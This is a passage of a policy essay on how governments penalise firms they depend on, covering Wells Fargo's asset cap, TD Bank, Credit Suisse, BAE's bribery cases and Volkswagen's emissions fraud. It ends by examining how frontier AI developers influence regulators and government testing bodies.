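The Federal Reserve tried a different penalty on Wells Fargo, one of the four largest American banks. Under pressure to meet sales targets, staff had opened as many as 3.5 million accounts that customers might not have authorised. In February 2018 the Fed barred the bank from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017, about $1.95 trillion in assets. According to Better Markets' *The Fed removed the asset cap imposed on Wells Fargo* (2025), Fed chair Janet Yellen said the order would keep Wells Fargo from expanding until it could do so safely. The bank also agreed to replace four directors.

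Before the cap could be lifted, Wells Fargo had to improve its governance and risk management and have a third party review the changes, according to the Federal Reserve (2025). The original order provided for a first review by September 2018, but the Fed did not lift the cap until 3 June 2025, after more than seven years and two changes of president. It kept the rest of the order in force until March 2026. By then the bank had completed two outside reviews and had also been required to show that the new programme was effective, according to the Federal Reserve (2026).

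The cap did little harm beyond Wells Fargo because customers could go to other banks. When the country did need Wells Fargo to lend during the pandemic, the Fed relaxed the cap. In April 2020 it stopped counting emergency loans to small firms towards the limit, but required the bank to give up the profit on them. This resembles the Pentagon's waivers for BP, except that the Fed also ensured that the bank would not gain from the exception.

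A rough estimate is that the cap cost Wells Fargo about $20 billion in profit over seven years, ten times HSBC's settlement. This assumes that without the cap the bank's assets would have grown by 4% a year and each extra dollar of assets would have earned one cent a year in profit. On those assumptions, the cap cost about $390 million in the first year, close to the $300 million to $400 million that the bank predicted for 2018. The annual cost rose to about $5.7 billion by the seventh year because the gap between the bank's permitted size and its desired size widened every year. The real total could be considerably lower, since the disgraced bank might have grown slowly anyway and could still expand businesses that need few assets. It could also be higher, since JPMorgan Chase grew by more than half over the same seven years.

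A growth cap thus costs a bank more the longer it delays reform, whereas a fine costs the same however long reform takes. The regulator only has to leave the cap in place. The cap is weakest in the early years, when managers may find it cheaper to put up with it than to rebuild their controls. This may help explain why Wells Fargo took so long.

There is reasonable evidence that the bank improved. Michael Barr, the Fed governor who led supervision until February 2025, called the result "successful remediation to the required standard", according to Reg Report's *Fed removes growth restriction on Wells Fargo* (2025). He credited management, the board and strict supervision, and warned that all three would have to continue. President Biden had appointed Barr, so Barr's support makes it less likely that the Fed released the bank merely to suit the Trump administration.

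Misconduct continued to surface while the cap was in force. In December 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau ordered Wells Fargo to pay $3.7 billion over mishandled car loans, mortgages and bank accounts, though some of that conduct predated the cap. In a June 2025 letter, Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee also listed a $35 million fine for failing to act in investment clients' best interest and the bureau's claim that the bank had not protected customers from fraud on Zelle, a payment service. The bureau had dropped the Zelle case that March, under new leadership. Better risk management should eventually reduce such cases, but more thorough checks may at first uncover more past misconduct.

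### TD Bank: a conviction and a cap together

The American arm of Canada's Toronto-Dominion Bank committed an offence similar to HSBC's a decade later. It failed to update its anti-money-laundering controls from 2014 to 2023 because senior executives prioritised a "flat cost paradigm", according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. TD Bank, N.A.* Axios' *TD Bank pleads guilty in DOJ money laundering case* (2024) reported that the bank did not automatically monitor about $18.3 trillion in transactions between January 2018 and April 2024.

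In October 2024 TD became the first bank to plead guilty to conspiring to launder money. It agreed to pay the agencies about $3.09 billion in total and accepted five years' probation and a monitor (Financial Services Perspectives (2024)). The OCC, whose plans had been unclear to prosecutors in the HSBC case, announced its own penalty on the day of TD's plea. It also capped the assets of TD's two American banks at $434 billion, their total on 30 September 2024.

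The OCC can tighten this cap if TD misses its deadlines for complying with the order, making the bank shrink by up to 7%, or about $30 billion, according to ASIS International's *TD Bank Pled Guilty*. This gives TD's managers a stronger reason to act early than Wells Fargo's managers had. TD also needs the OCC's permission to open branches or offer new products. Fortune (2024) noted that the cap does not cover TD's Canadian business or its American trading operations.

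Under the assumptions used for Wells Fargo, TD's cap would cost about $350 million in its first two years, much less than the fines, and about $4.6 billion if it lasted seven years. Both figures probably understate the harm, because TD had spent two decades expanding in the United States by buying other banks, and a cap rules out any large purchase. When TD pleaded guilty, it had little evidence that it was fixing its problems beyond its chief executive's statement that he was "100% confident" of success. Wells Fargo needed seven years to satisfy the Fed, so even a sincere effort at TD might take a long time to prove.

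American officials could also take more risk in prosecuting TD than in prosecuting HSBC. TD was only the tenth-largest bank in the United States, so its conviction does not prove that prosecutors would now treat a bank as important as HSBC the same way.

### Planning for a bank's failure

Protected licences and growth caps both keep the bank open. Since the 2008 financial crisis, governments have also tried to make it safer to let a large bank fail. A resolution plan sets out how to wind up a failing bank without stopping essential services such as payments and access to deposits. In the United States, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 requires large banks to prepare for bankruptcy and lets the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) take over a failing group if ordinary bankruptcy would be too disruptive.

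At a U.S. House of Representatives hearing, law professor David Skeel (2013) described how the FDIC meant to use this power. A large banking group has a holding company at the top, which owns the banks that serve the public. The FDIC would seize only the holding company and transfer its assets, including those banks, to a temporary new company. Shareholders and long-term bondholders would stay behind in the old company and absorb the losses. Suppose a holding company has $50 billion of shareholders' money and $50 billion of long-term bonds, and the group loses $70 billion. The shareholders would lose everything and the bondholders would lose $20 billion, but the banks would keep operating as usual.

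Such a plan would make severe penalties more believable, because an enforcer could ruin a bank's shareholders without disrupting the services that the state needs, such as depositors' access to their money. But the plan would not fully address the fear in the HSBC case, because it only allocates financial losses. A bank that has lost its charter can't legally take deposits however much capital it has, so the authorities would also have to transfer its business to another licensed bank.

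Skeel doubted that officials would use the power on any of the six largest American banks, and thought they might well prefer a bailout. John Taylor, an economist at the same hearing, expected policymakers to bypass the law in a crisis. Michael Krimminger, a former FDIC general counsel, replied that regulators had rescued firms in 2008 because their only alternative was an unsuitable bankruptcy process. He believed a rescue was no longer inevitable now that they had another option, though he accepted that markets would have to be convinced.

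Credit Suisse came close to failing in March 2023 as depositors rapidly withdrew their money. Swiss authorities had a resolution plan ready, but over a weekend they instead arranged for UBS, the country's largest bank, to buy Credit Suisse for about 3 billion francs. The central bank provided emergency loans, and the government promised to cover up to 9 billion francs of UBS's losses. The finance minister, Karin Keller-Sutter, said afterwards that following the plan would have set off an international financial crisis. But the Financial Stability Board, an international body of regulators, concluded later that year that the plan was workable.

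Taxpayers lost nothing, because UBS gave up the guarantee within five months. But Credit Suisse's shareholders, who should have lost everything under the plan, received UBS shares, while the regulator wiped out about 16 billion francs of bonds designed to absorb losses. A Swiss court ruled in 2025 that the write-off had no legal basis, and the regulator appealed. Switzerland now has one global bank instead of two, and would find it even harder to let UBS fail.

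The rescue makes it harder for any large bank to believe that its government would carry out a resolution plan. Swiss officials faced the choice that Kydland and Prescott described. They had good reason to announce the plan in advance, but once the crisis came, it looked worse than the alternative. An enforcer might do better because it can choose when to impose a penalty and need not act during a panic. BNP, for example, had six months' notice. But notice of a penalty that might destroy a bank could itself start a run, and the enforcer would then have to act during a panic, as the Swiss did.

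## BAE Systems and Volkswagen: enforcement from abroad

When American authorities pursued HSBC and BNP, the British and French governments asked them to be more lenient. Both banks paid their heaviest penalties to the United States, which needed them less than their home countries did. BAE Systems, Britain's largest arms maker, and Volkswagen, Germany's largest carmaker, allow a closer comparison because home and foreign enforcers each had to decide how to treat the same firm. The British government holds a special share in BAE that lets it block a foreign takeover, and the German state of Lower Saxony has a fifth of the votes in Volkswagen.

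### The inquiry into BAE's Saudi contracts

BAE had supplied Saudi Arabia with military aircraft since the 1980s under Al-Yamamah, an agreement between the two governments. In July 2004 the Serious Fraud Office (SFO), an independent British prosecutor, began to investigate whether the company had paid bribes in connection with the agreement. In November 2005, after the SFO demanded details of payments to agents, BAE's lawyers wrote to the Attorney General, who oversees the SFO. They argued that the inquiry would damage relations with Saudi Arabia and cause Britain to lose its largest export contract in a decade, a sale of Typhoon fighters.

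The Cabinet Secretary, Britain's most senior civil servant, made similar points and added that Britain needed Saudi help against terrorism. But Britain had joined the OECD's convention against bribing foreign officials, and Article 5 of the convention forbids prosecutors to be influenced by the national economic interest or by the effect on relations with another state. In January 2006 the Attorney General and the SFO's director, Robert Wardle, let the inquiry continue.

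Later that year the SFO was about to gain access to Swiss bank accounts. According to the High Court's *Corner House Research & Campaign Against Arms Trade* (2008), Saudi representatives then told the Prime Minister's chief of staff that Saudi Arabia would cancel the Typhoon purchase and end its close intelligence and diplomatic cooperation unless the inquiry stopped. A newspaper had attributed the threat to Prince Bandar bin Sultan. The court assumed this was correct because the government did not dispute it, but stressed that the prince had had no chance to give his own account.

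Wardle's deputy, Helen Garlick, was sceptical at first, since officials had predicted the same harm a year earlier and it had not happened. Wardle met the British ambassador to Saudi Arabia three times, and the ambassador told him that "British lives on British streets were at risk". Wardle considered letting BAE plead guilty to limited charges, but Prime Minister Tony Blair and the Attorney General were told at a meeting that this would probably offend the Saudi royal family just as much. Blair urged the Attorney General to think again on grounds of national security, though he also mentioned the trouble the inquiry was causing for the Typhoon negotiations. On 14 December 2006 Wardle ended the inquiry, saying that he had given no weight to commercial interests.

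Unlike in the earlier cases, the collateral harm would come from BAE's customer, Saudi Arabia, and nobody argued that Britain would lose BAE itself. Saudi Arabia could choose whether to inflict the harm and had its own reasons for wanting the inquiry to end, which made the claim unusually hard to check. Wardle had no intelligence sources of his own and relied on officials whose government also wanted the contract. Withdrawing would have hurt Saudi Arabia too, because its leaders had made counter-terrorism a priority. But they regarded the United States as their main security partner, so they could probably manage without Britain more easily than Britain could without them.

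### Why the House of Lords upheld the decision

Two campaign groups, Corner House Research and Campaign Against Arms Trade, challenged Wardle's decision. In April 2008 the High Court ruled for them, holding that an official may submit to a threat only after showing a court that he had no alternative. In July the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, unanimously reversed the ruling.

Lord Bingham, who gave the main opinion, thought the High Court had asked the wrong question. New Law Journal's *Law Reports* (2008) summarises the issue as whether Wardle had stayed within the discretion Parliament gave him when he decided that protecting British lives outweighed pursuing an important bribery case. His decision could be lawful even if the judges disagreed with it. He had consulted the ambassador, the most expert source available, and the Attorney General had left the decision to him.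 The SFO had also considered trying to persuade the Saudis to withdraw the threat, but the ambassador thought this would not work. Bingham doubted that a responsible official could have decided otherwise on those facts. In *Opinions of the Lords of Appeal* (Bingham, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2008), Baroness Hale agreed that the decision was lawful but did not accept that it was the only one open to Wardle.

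The Lords declined to decide whether Wardle had complied with Article 5. The convention leaves disputes about its meaning to a working group of member states, and a ruling by British judges would have limited the government's freedom to negotiate there, as the legal blog Head of Legal explains. Wardle had in any case testified that he would have stopped the inquiry even if Article 5 forbade it. Corner House concluded that nobody could enforce the article in Britain.

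The High Court's test could have served as the kind of commitment that Kydland and Prescott thought governments lacked. If officials cannot lawfully give in, a foreign government gains less by threatening them. But this works only if the foreign government believes it, and the Lords heard evidence that the Saudis found it hard to accept that a British prime minister could not stop an investigation. Britain might have had to suffer the threatened harm once to convince them, and Wardle could reasonably refuse to risk lives for that. Under the Lords' more lenient test, however, other governments now know that a grave enough threat can lawfully end a British inquiry. Before the decision, the Attorney General had worried that stopping the investigation would look like giving in to threats.

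### BAE's settlements in Washington and London

The day before the inquiry closed, Garlick warned that the United States might take up the case. According to BAE Systems (2010), American prosecutors had already been examining the company's payments in Saudi Arabia and elsewhere since 2005, although their investigation became public only in June 2007.

BAE gave US authorities grounds to act through a promise it made in 2000, when it was expanding in America. It told the Defense and Justice departments that its businesses outside the country would follow the US Foreign Corrupt Practices Act's ban on bribing foreign officials. According to the US Department of Justice's *BAE Systems PLC Pleads Guilty*, it broke that promise. BAE paid secret sales advisers more than £135 million and $14 million through a company in the British Virgin Islands. It also agreed to send over £10 million and $9 million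 to an intermediary's Swiss account, knowing that some of the money would very probably reach a Saudi official. In March 2010 it pleaded guilty to conspiring to defraud the United States, paid a $400 million fine and accepted a monitor for three years.

The SFO settled its remaining BAE cases at the same time. BAE admitted failing to keep proper accounting records of payments to an adviser who had helped it sell a radar system to Tanzania. It agreed to pay £30 million, including any fine. In return the SFO closed all its investigations of BAE and promised not to prosecute the group for anything it had done before February 2010, even offences the SFO did not know about.

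BAE had paid the adviser's companies about $12.4 million on a contract worth about $40 million, but prosecutors told the court that they did not allege he had used any of it improperly. Mr Justice Bean thought it "naive in the extreme" to regard the adviser as just a well-paid lobbyist, according to CMS's *BAE "accounting offence" settlement grudgingly allowed by Court*. Like Judge O'Connor in the Boeing case, he disliked the agreement but had no power to change it, and he could not sentence BAE for an offence that prosecutors had not charged. He set the fine at £500,000 and said the deal put moral pressure on him to keep it low, because every extra pound would come out of the money for Tanzania. According to OCCRP's *BAE to Pay US$ 46 million for Tanzanian Education* (2012), BAE later agreed to spend the other £29.5 million, plus interest, on education there. The American fine was about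 nine times the whole British settlement and more than 500 times the British fine.

Dependence and the law of the time both contributed to the gap. British prosecutors had to prove corrupt intent and the involvement of a company's directors. In the Saudi case, BAE maintained that the Saudi government had approved the payments, which would have made them lawful commissions. The law firm CMS thinks BAE would have had almost no defence under the Bribery Act 2010, which made it an offence for a company to fail to prevent bribery.

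### The American government needed BAE too

The United States also bought from BAE, which was the fifth-largest supplier of defence materials to the American government, according to the US Department of Justice's *United States' Sentencing Memorandum* (2010). BAE still received the maximum fine of $400 million, twice its agreed gain of $200 million. The same rule later limited Boeing's fines. But prosecutors calculated BAE's gain by adding up its undisclosed payments and subtracting those that were probably legitimate. They considered counting the profit BAE would have lost if the government had excluded it from contracts, but rejected that figure as too speculative. The true gain may have been far larger, given that BAE's sales were £18.5 billion in 2008.

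Prosecutors also chose the charge carefully. European law required governments to exclude firms convicted of corruption from public contracts, which provided most of BAE's business. According to a passage of the memorandum quoted in FCPA Professor (2010), the charge against BAE made exclusion unlikely.

The conviction did trigger an American ban on taking part in arms exports. The State Department imposed the ban on 16 May 2011 and lifted it the same day, according to its *Statutory Debarment and Reinstatement of BAE Systems plc* (2011). It found that BAE had dealt with the causes of the offence. BP's automatic exclusion gave the government leverage because it lasted until the EPA was satisfied, whereas the State Department had settled its terms with BAE before the ban began. BAE agreed to a civil fine of up to $79 million, according to BAE Systems (2011), and three subsidiaries outside America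 faced a presumption that the department would refuse them export licences. The department lifted the restriction on BAE's Saudi subsidiary in 2020, according to its notice.

By 2010 BAE had replaced nearly all its top leaders, ended most of its contracts with sales advisers and set up a panel of outside lawyers to vet new ones. It made many of these changes before it began plea negotiations, while American and British authorities were still investigating, so the American fine cannot have caused all of them.

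In August 2026 BAE's American subsidiary, which had no part in the earlier crimes, agreed to pay $36 million over 104 export violations. Lester (2026) reports in *BAE Systems' US subsidiary agrees $36 million ITAR settlement* that they included 38 unauthorised transfers of technical data to China. BAE is allowed to spend half the money on compliance. The State Department again decided against a ban, partly because BAE had reported the violations itself. Britain too now punishes arms suppliers for bribery while leaving them able to win contracts. In May 2026 an English court approved a deferred prosecution agreement with the defence contractor Ultra Electronics that included a £10 million penalty. According to Henty and Bayliss (2026) in *Ultra Electronics*, the court took into account that failing to prevent bribery does not automatically exclude a firm from public contracts.

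### Volkswagen's test-detecting software

Diesel engines produce nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs. Carmakers can remove most of them from the exhaust, but doing so uses more fuel, wears out parts or consumes a fluid that the owner has to refill. Volkswagen avoided these drawbacks with software that recognised a laboratory test from clues such as the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed and how long the engine had been running. The car cleaned its exhaust fully during a test but much less on the road, where it could emit up to 40 times the American limit. Volkswagen installed the software in about 11 million cars, including some 8.5 million in the European Union and fewer than 600,000 in the United States.

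Lower Saxony, where Volkswagen has its headquarters, appoints two of the 20 members of the company's supervisory board. A special law requires a majority of more than 80% for major shareholder decisions, so the state can block them with its 20% of the votes. Volkswagen employed more than 270,000 people in Germany when the scandal broke.

The regulator, the Kraftfahrt-Bundesamt (KBA), is a federal agency under the transport ministry. European law let a manufacturer seek approval in any member state and then sell the car in all of them, so a strict authority risked losing business to a lenient one. The KBA relied on laboratory tests of cars that manufacturers supplied, and did not routinely examine software or test cars on the road.

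No public evidence shows that the KBA knew about Volkswagen's software before September 2015, though it had reason to look. The European Commission's research laboratory had reported in 2011 that diesel cars emitted far more on the road than in tests. Once the fraud was public, the KBA rejected Volkswagen's offer of a voluntary recall and ordered it to repair 2.4 million cars in Germany. But the KBA did not fine the company, and in December 2016 the Commission began legal proceedings against Germany and several other countries for failing to penalise Volkswagen. In 2023 a German court ruled that the KBA had unlawfully approved repaired software for one Volkswagen model, because the software still reduced exhaust cleaning in cool weather.

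A small research group, the International Council on Clean Transportation, started the work that exposed the fraud. It expected American diesels to be clean, because American limits were stricter, and hoped to use them as an example for Europe. In 2013 engineers at West Virginia University drove three diesel cars around California with portable measuring equipment. The two Volkswagens emitted roughly 5 to 35 times the limit, although both passed when California's air regulator tested them in its laboratory. The third car, a BMW, mostly complied.

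Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled its American cars in late 2014. California tested them again and found that they still emitted too much. The state and the EPA then refused to approve Volkswagen's 2016 diesel models until it explained the difference, and in September 2015 the company admitted what it had done. Volkswagen could not sell the new cars without the regulators' approval, which gave them the same kind of leverage that the FAA had over Boeing's production. They also had measurements independent of the company, which Japan's nuclear regulator lacked at Hamaoka.

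### American and German penalties

Volkswagen agreed in 2016 to spend up to $14.7 billion in the United States, most of it on buying back or repairing cars and compensating their owners. In 2017 it pleaded guilty to three felonies, paid $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties and accepted a monitor. Prosecutors in Braunschweig, Germany, fined it €1 billion in 2018.

The American penalties came to about $7,300 for each car sold in the United States with the software. The German fine came to about €93 for each of the 10.7 million cars it covered worldwide. Separate German fines on Volkswagen's subsidiaries Audi and Porsche raise that figure to roughly €200.

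German law explains much of the difference. It had no corporate criminal liability, so prosecutors treated the case as a failure of supervision, for which the maximum punishment was €5 million. The other €995 million of the fine was an estimate of what Volkswagen had gained. Parliament had set the limit before the scandal, so the low fine is not evidence that prosecutors were protecting the firm. But legislators have been slow to change the rule. A bill to allow fines of up to 10% of a large company's turnover lapsed in 2021.

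Germany had more success than the United States against individuals. American courts imprisoned two Volkswagen employees, for 40 months and seven years, but neither had run the company. The United States also charged Volkswagen's former chief executive, Martin Winterkorn, but Germany would not extradite him. In 2023 a Munich court gave Audi's former chief executive a suspended sentence. In 2025 a court in Braunschweig convicted four former Volkswagen managers and engineers and sentenced two of them to prison, one for four and a half years. Winterkorn's trial in Germany opened in 2024 but soon stopped because of his health. A foreign state can take money from a company that wants to keep selling in its market, but it usually needs the home state's help to imprison the people in charge.

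Volkswagen survived penalties many times larger than any Germany had imposed, and in 2016 it sold more vehicles than any other carmaker. Germany could therefore have punished it harder without putting it out of business. That November the company announced up to 23,000 job cuts in Germany, mainly to raise its low profits and pay for electric cars, though the cost of the scandal added to the pressure. American officials had little reason to consider those jobs. This made their threat of punishment more believable, but it also means that a foreign enforcer can do more harm than good without noticing.

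### A power to test cars and fine their makers

In 2018 the European Union adopted a regulation intended to make enforcement less dependent on a carmaker's home country. Since September 2020 the European Commission has been able to test cars already on sale, order recalls and fine a manufacturer up to €30,000 for each car that breaks the rules. National authorities must also test a minimum number of cars every year. The Commission cannot add a fine if a member state has already punished the same violation, so a small national penalty could protect a firm from a larger European one.

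The Commission's research laboratory has tested cars under the regulation and published results, but the Commission does not appear to have fined any manufacturer. Firms may now be complying, especially since Europe introduced compulsory road tests in 2017, or the Commission may be reluctant to impose fines. The maximum fine is too large to be credible in a case like Volkswagen's. For 8.5 million cars it would come to €255 billion, more than the company's worldwide revenue in 2015. The Commission can set a lower fine, but no firm yet knows how large it would be.

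The Commission depends less on Volkswagen than Lower Saxony does, but it still answers to governments that want to protect their car industries. In 2025, after carmakers warned of heavy fines, the EU let them meet that year's carbon dioxide target as an average over three years. The fines would have come under a different law, but the change suggests that moving enforcement to Brussels reduces the influence of dependence on an industry without removing it.

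### Favouritism and interruption

Enforcers may also be tougher on foreign firms because those firms compete with domestic ones. The day before the EPA publicly accused Volkswagen, the Justice Department announced a deferred prosecution agreement with General Motors, which had concealed an ignition defect linked to 124 deaths. General Motors, which the American government had rescued in 2009, forfeited $900 million and avoided a conviction, while Volkswagen paid far more and had to plead guilty.

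Other cases fit the suspicion less well. The Japanese carmaker Toyota had received a similar agreement in 2014 for misleading customers about safety. In 2024 the American engine maker Cummins paid a $1.675 billion civil penalty, slightly more than Volkswagen's, over software in pickup trucks that defeated emissions tests, though prosecutors did not charge it with a crime. Volkswagen's employees had also destroyed evidence and lied to regulators for over a year, which would justify a harsher outcome regardless of the company's nationality. Firms and governments will have the same suspicion about how Europe uses its power over American AI developers, whatever the merits of a case.

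Home states cannot count on foreign enforcement continuing, either. In February 2025 President Trump told the Justice Department to pause new investigations under the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act for 180 days, arguing that enforcement put American companies at a disadvantage. The department resumed in June under guidelines that favour cases in which identifiable American firms lost business because of bribery. A company like BAE, which competes with American arms makers, might still be a target. Foreign firms whose bribes hurt only other foreigners are less likely targets, as are American firms whose rivals are all abroad.

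Britain, France and Switzerland responded in March 2025 by forming a joint anti-corruption task force. Each has large companies it would be reluctant to punish, but a British prosecutor has less reason to spare a French or Swiss company.

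## How frontier AI developers influence their regulators

BAE and Volkswagen had dealt with their home governments for decades before their scandals. Frontier AI developers began lobbying in earnest only around 2023, and governments are still writing many of the rules that will apply to them. Most research on the developers' influence therefore concerns how officials make rules. There is much less evidence on whether officials treat developers leniently when they break the rules.

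### Interviews with policy experts

Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024 for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*. Most of the experts were academics or think-tank staff in the United States. The researchers showed them a list of 15 ways an industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most for AI.

| Channel of influence | What it involves | Interviews naming it (of 17) |
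|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering which problems and remedies officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying, private meetings, dinners and briefings | 13 |
| Academic capture | Funding researchers, or supplying the computing power they need | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding facts about models, or releasing only flattering ones | 9 |
| Status | Officials' deference to technical experts and famous executives | 7 |
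| Media capture | Paying for coverage and co-hosting media events | 7 |

AI developers sometimes set the agenda by turning a political argument into a technical one. A former congressional staffer compared this to arguing with the military about strategy using the military's own statistics, which it knows better than anyone. Developers also publish their own safety policies, which officials may then use as the starting point for legislation.

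These numbers measure which channels the experts considered important, not how often companies use them or whether they work. The researchers did not choose the experts at random, interviewed nobody then working for a developer, and prompted everyone with the same list. The experts also named 14 goals that AI regulation should serve, so they would have struggled to agree on the account of the public interest that Carpenter and Moss require. Most of them did not think companies had captured American AI policy. They mainly feared that companies would capture it, and that the result would be weak rules or none.

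### Counting capture in news reports

For *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), Birhane, Angius and colleagues drew up a list of 27 mechanisms of capture and looked for them in 100 news articles. They drew 25 of the articles at random from a collection that researchers had built up while following the subject. The other 75 were Reuters reports published around three international AI summits and the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act. The team found 249 instances of these mechanisms, and only 11 articles contained none.

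The most common mechanisms involved shaping public debate, for example by playing down risks. Evasion of the law came next, with 17 articles describing companies that disregarded existing laws and 14 describing companies that stretched the laws' meaning. But infringing copyright, for example, does not in itself influence a regulator, so the total includes much that Carpenter and Moss would not call capture.

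The choice of articles also affected the results. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles from the researchers' collection but only 3% of those from Reuters. For staff moving between government and industry, the figures were 24% and 5%. Neither set can show how common these practices are, because journalists report what is new and visible, and much lobbying is neither new nor visible. The articles were also hard to classify. Two people read each one independently, and for 35 of the 100 they had no mechanism in common until they discussed their differences. Birhane and colleagues say their study cannot show whether any mechanism changed policy, but they urge policymakers to treat capture as an emergency.

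Both studies found that companies argue against regulation by claiming that the state depends on them. The experts in Wei and colleagues' study said that companies regularly told officials that rules would make the United States lose an "AI arms race" with China. Birhane and colleagues found that appeals to the national interest were the third most common justification in the articles they studied, after the claims that regulation stifles innovation and that it creates red tape. Such claims may be true, but the oil industry in Stigler's work also cited national security to justify its import quotas.

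### Election spending and changes of job

Only four of the experts interviewed in 2024 considered donations and gifts an important channel. Two years later, two networks of super PACs (committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections) fought over AI policy in the American midterms. Leading the Future, whose backers include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, wants light federal regulation. It spent at least $54 million, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Public First, which wants stricter rules, said it had spent more than $63 million. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave it $1 million, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). Anthropic itself gave millions to an associated nonprofit, on condition that the money not be spent on elections.

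The networks' largest contest was a Democratic primary in New York in June. Leading the Future spent $8 million against Alex Bores, who had written the state's AI law, and Public First spent $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but the victory cost Leading the Future a planned second donation of $25 million, which Brockman withdrew after protests from OpenAI's employees. According to Sledge, only 5% of the two networks' direct spending had gone to closely contested general-election races by late October. Sledge's sources thought the industry had realised how unpopular it was.

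Of the 48 congressional candidates whom Leading the Future backed, 41 won, compared with 10 of the 17 backed by Public First. These results are weak evidence of the power of money, because many of Leading the Future's candidates were in safe seats. Winners also do not always do what their donors want. The network spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the next governor of Florida, who then came out in favour of state AI regulation. But Leading the Future's opponents have the harder task in Congress, because a bill must pass both houses and usually needs 60 votes in the Senate, while a group that wants no law only has to block it.

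These figures leave out Elon Musk, the largest donor with a stake in a frontier developer. Musk, whose companies include xAI, put more than $445 million into the election, NDTV Profit reported. He also has interests in rockets, satellites and cars, so nobody can say how much of this money concerned AI.

People also move between developers and government. A senior aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, left for Microsoft. Microsoft was later the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first AI forum, Wei and colleagues report. Cédric O, a former French digital minister, took a stake in the French developer Mistral and lobbied for an exemption from the AI Act that would have benefited the company. In 2025 Rishi Sunak, who as prime minister had founded Britain's AI testing institute, became an adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft. OpenAI hired George Osborne, the former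 British finance minister who had warned American officials against prosecuting HSBC, to work with governments. In the other direction, Sriram Krishnan left Andreessen's investment firm to advise the White House on AI.

Birhane and colleagues found ten prominent moves in their articles, six of them in the United States. In four of the ten cases, the official held a stake in a company while in office. These examples cannot show how many officials make such moves or what they did for their future employers. The experts disagreed about how much the practice mattered in 2024, but some expected it to grow once rules took effect. One pointed out that whoever wrote the first AI rules would be in great demand. An official who expects a job offer has a reason not to antagonise potential employers, as did the offshore inspector who was negotiating a job with a company he was inspecting.

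### Testing bodies that need the developers' cooperation

The British and American governments each have a body that tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone carry out a cyberattack. The UK AI Security Institute is part of the government's technology department, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation is part of the Commerce Department. Neither body is a regulator. They cannot stop a developer from releasing a model, whereas the FAA can withhold its approval from Boeing.

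Testing bodies need the models themselves, ideally before release, while the developer can still fix a problem easily. They also want versions with the safeguards turned off, to learn what a model could do for somebody who got round them. Developers do not sell such versions. Even a testing body with its own supercomputer depends on developers, because they usually keep their best models on servers they control. Testers have to send their questions to those servers, and the developer can limit how many they send and how quickly.

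Both bodies have recruited from the developers too. The British institute's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and the American body's first head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, had worked at OpenAI. The American body's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, later joined Anthropic. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) notes that by most accounts both bodies had hired capable experts despite the government's pay scales and slow hiring. Former employees of a developer know where to look for faults in its models, but they may also have friends there and hope to return.

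In both countries, developers choose whether to give testers access to a model before its release. Several developers agreed to do so in principle at a British summit in November 2023, and OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with the American body in August 2024. Once a model is on sale, testers can use it as any customer would, but the developer can close an account that breaks its terms of use. Testers can run a model on their own machines without permission only if the developer has published its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. In 2025 the American body published a critical assessment of models from DeepSeek. It needed no permission, because anyone can download the models' weights, and it had little political reason to be gentle with a Chinese company.

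If government testers report unfavourable findings about a model, its developer could restrict their access without refusing it outright. It could provide the next model later, allow less time for testing or withhold the version without safeguards, and blame a tight release schedule. Testers who expect this may soften their report or share the worst findings only with the company. This risk is inferred from the incentives rather than from documented retaliation. Developers also have reasons to keep cooperating. Government testers can draw on classified knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks that a company cannot easily get elsewhere, and a public refusal could prompt legislators to make testing compulsory.

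Ball also points out that developers will share sensitive information only if they trust that an aggressive regulator will not use it against them. If a testing body passed its findings to prosecutors, developers might soon share less with it. Testers can partly avoid this problem by examining models on public sale, as engineers did with Volkswagen's cars. They cannot do this with models that a developer uses only internally, so breaches involving those models would be the hardest to detect.

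### Arguments against a powerful AI regulator

Some critics of regulation accept that capture is a danger and conclude that governments should do less. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) argues that officials will always depend on companies for expertise, because only the companies have much of the information officials need, such as how users behave. Wei and colleagues also think industry has to take part in making policy, but they would reduce reliance on it by paying for more expertise in government and civil society.

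Dickinson's main example is California's privacy law of 2018. Legislators passed it in a hurry to avoid a stricter ballot measure, and relied partly on wording from lobbyists. The large technology companies obtained favourable definitions rather than trying to block the bill. They could afford the cost of complying, which was a heavier burden for small rivals. Dickinson acknowledges that the law expanded users' rights.

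The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, expects the same to happen with AI safety rules. It cites the "Bootlegger and Baptist" theory, named after the bootleggers who profited from bans on selling alcohol and the Baptists who supported the bans on principle. On this view, sincere safety campaigners provide the moral case for rules that leading developers want because the rules would burden their competitors. Anthropic's support for stricter regulation is equally consistent with this theory and with a sincere concern about safety.

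There is little sign so far that developers want rules in order to exclude rivals. Only three of the 17 expert interviews touched on using AI policy to affect competition, and one expert thought regulatory barriers were irrelevant when training a model could cost a billion dollars. Ball, who is sceptical of a central regulator, notes that technology companies have rarely lobbied for such barriers in recent decades. Leading the Future spent its money opposing regulation. But if rules did drive out competitors, enforcement would be harder. R Street observes that five or six companies have taken turns at the technological frontier, with about ten more close behind. While that lasts, a government can punish one developer and turn to another, which it cannot do with Boeing.

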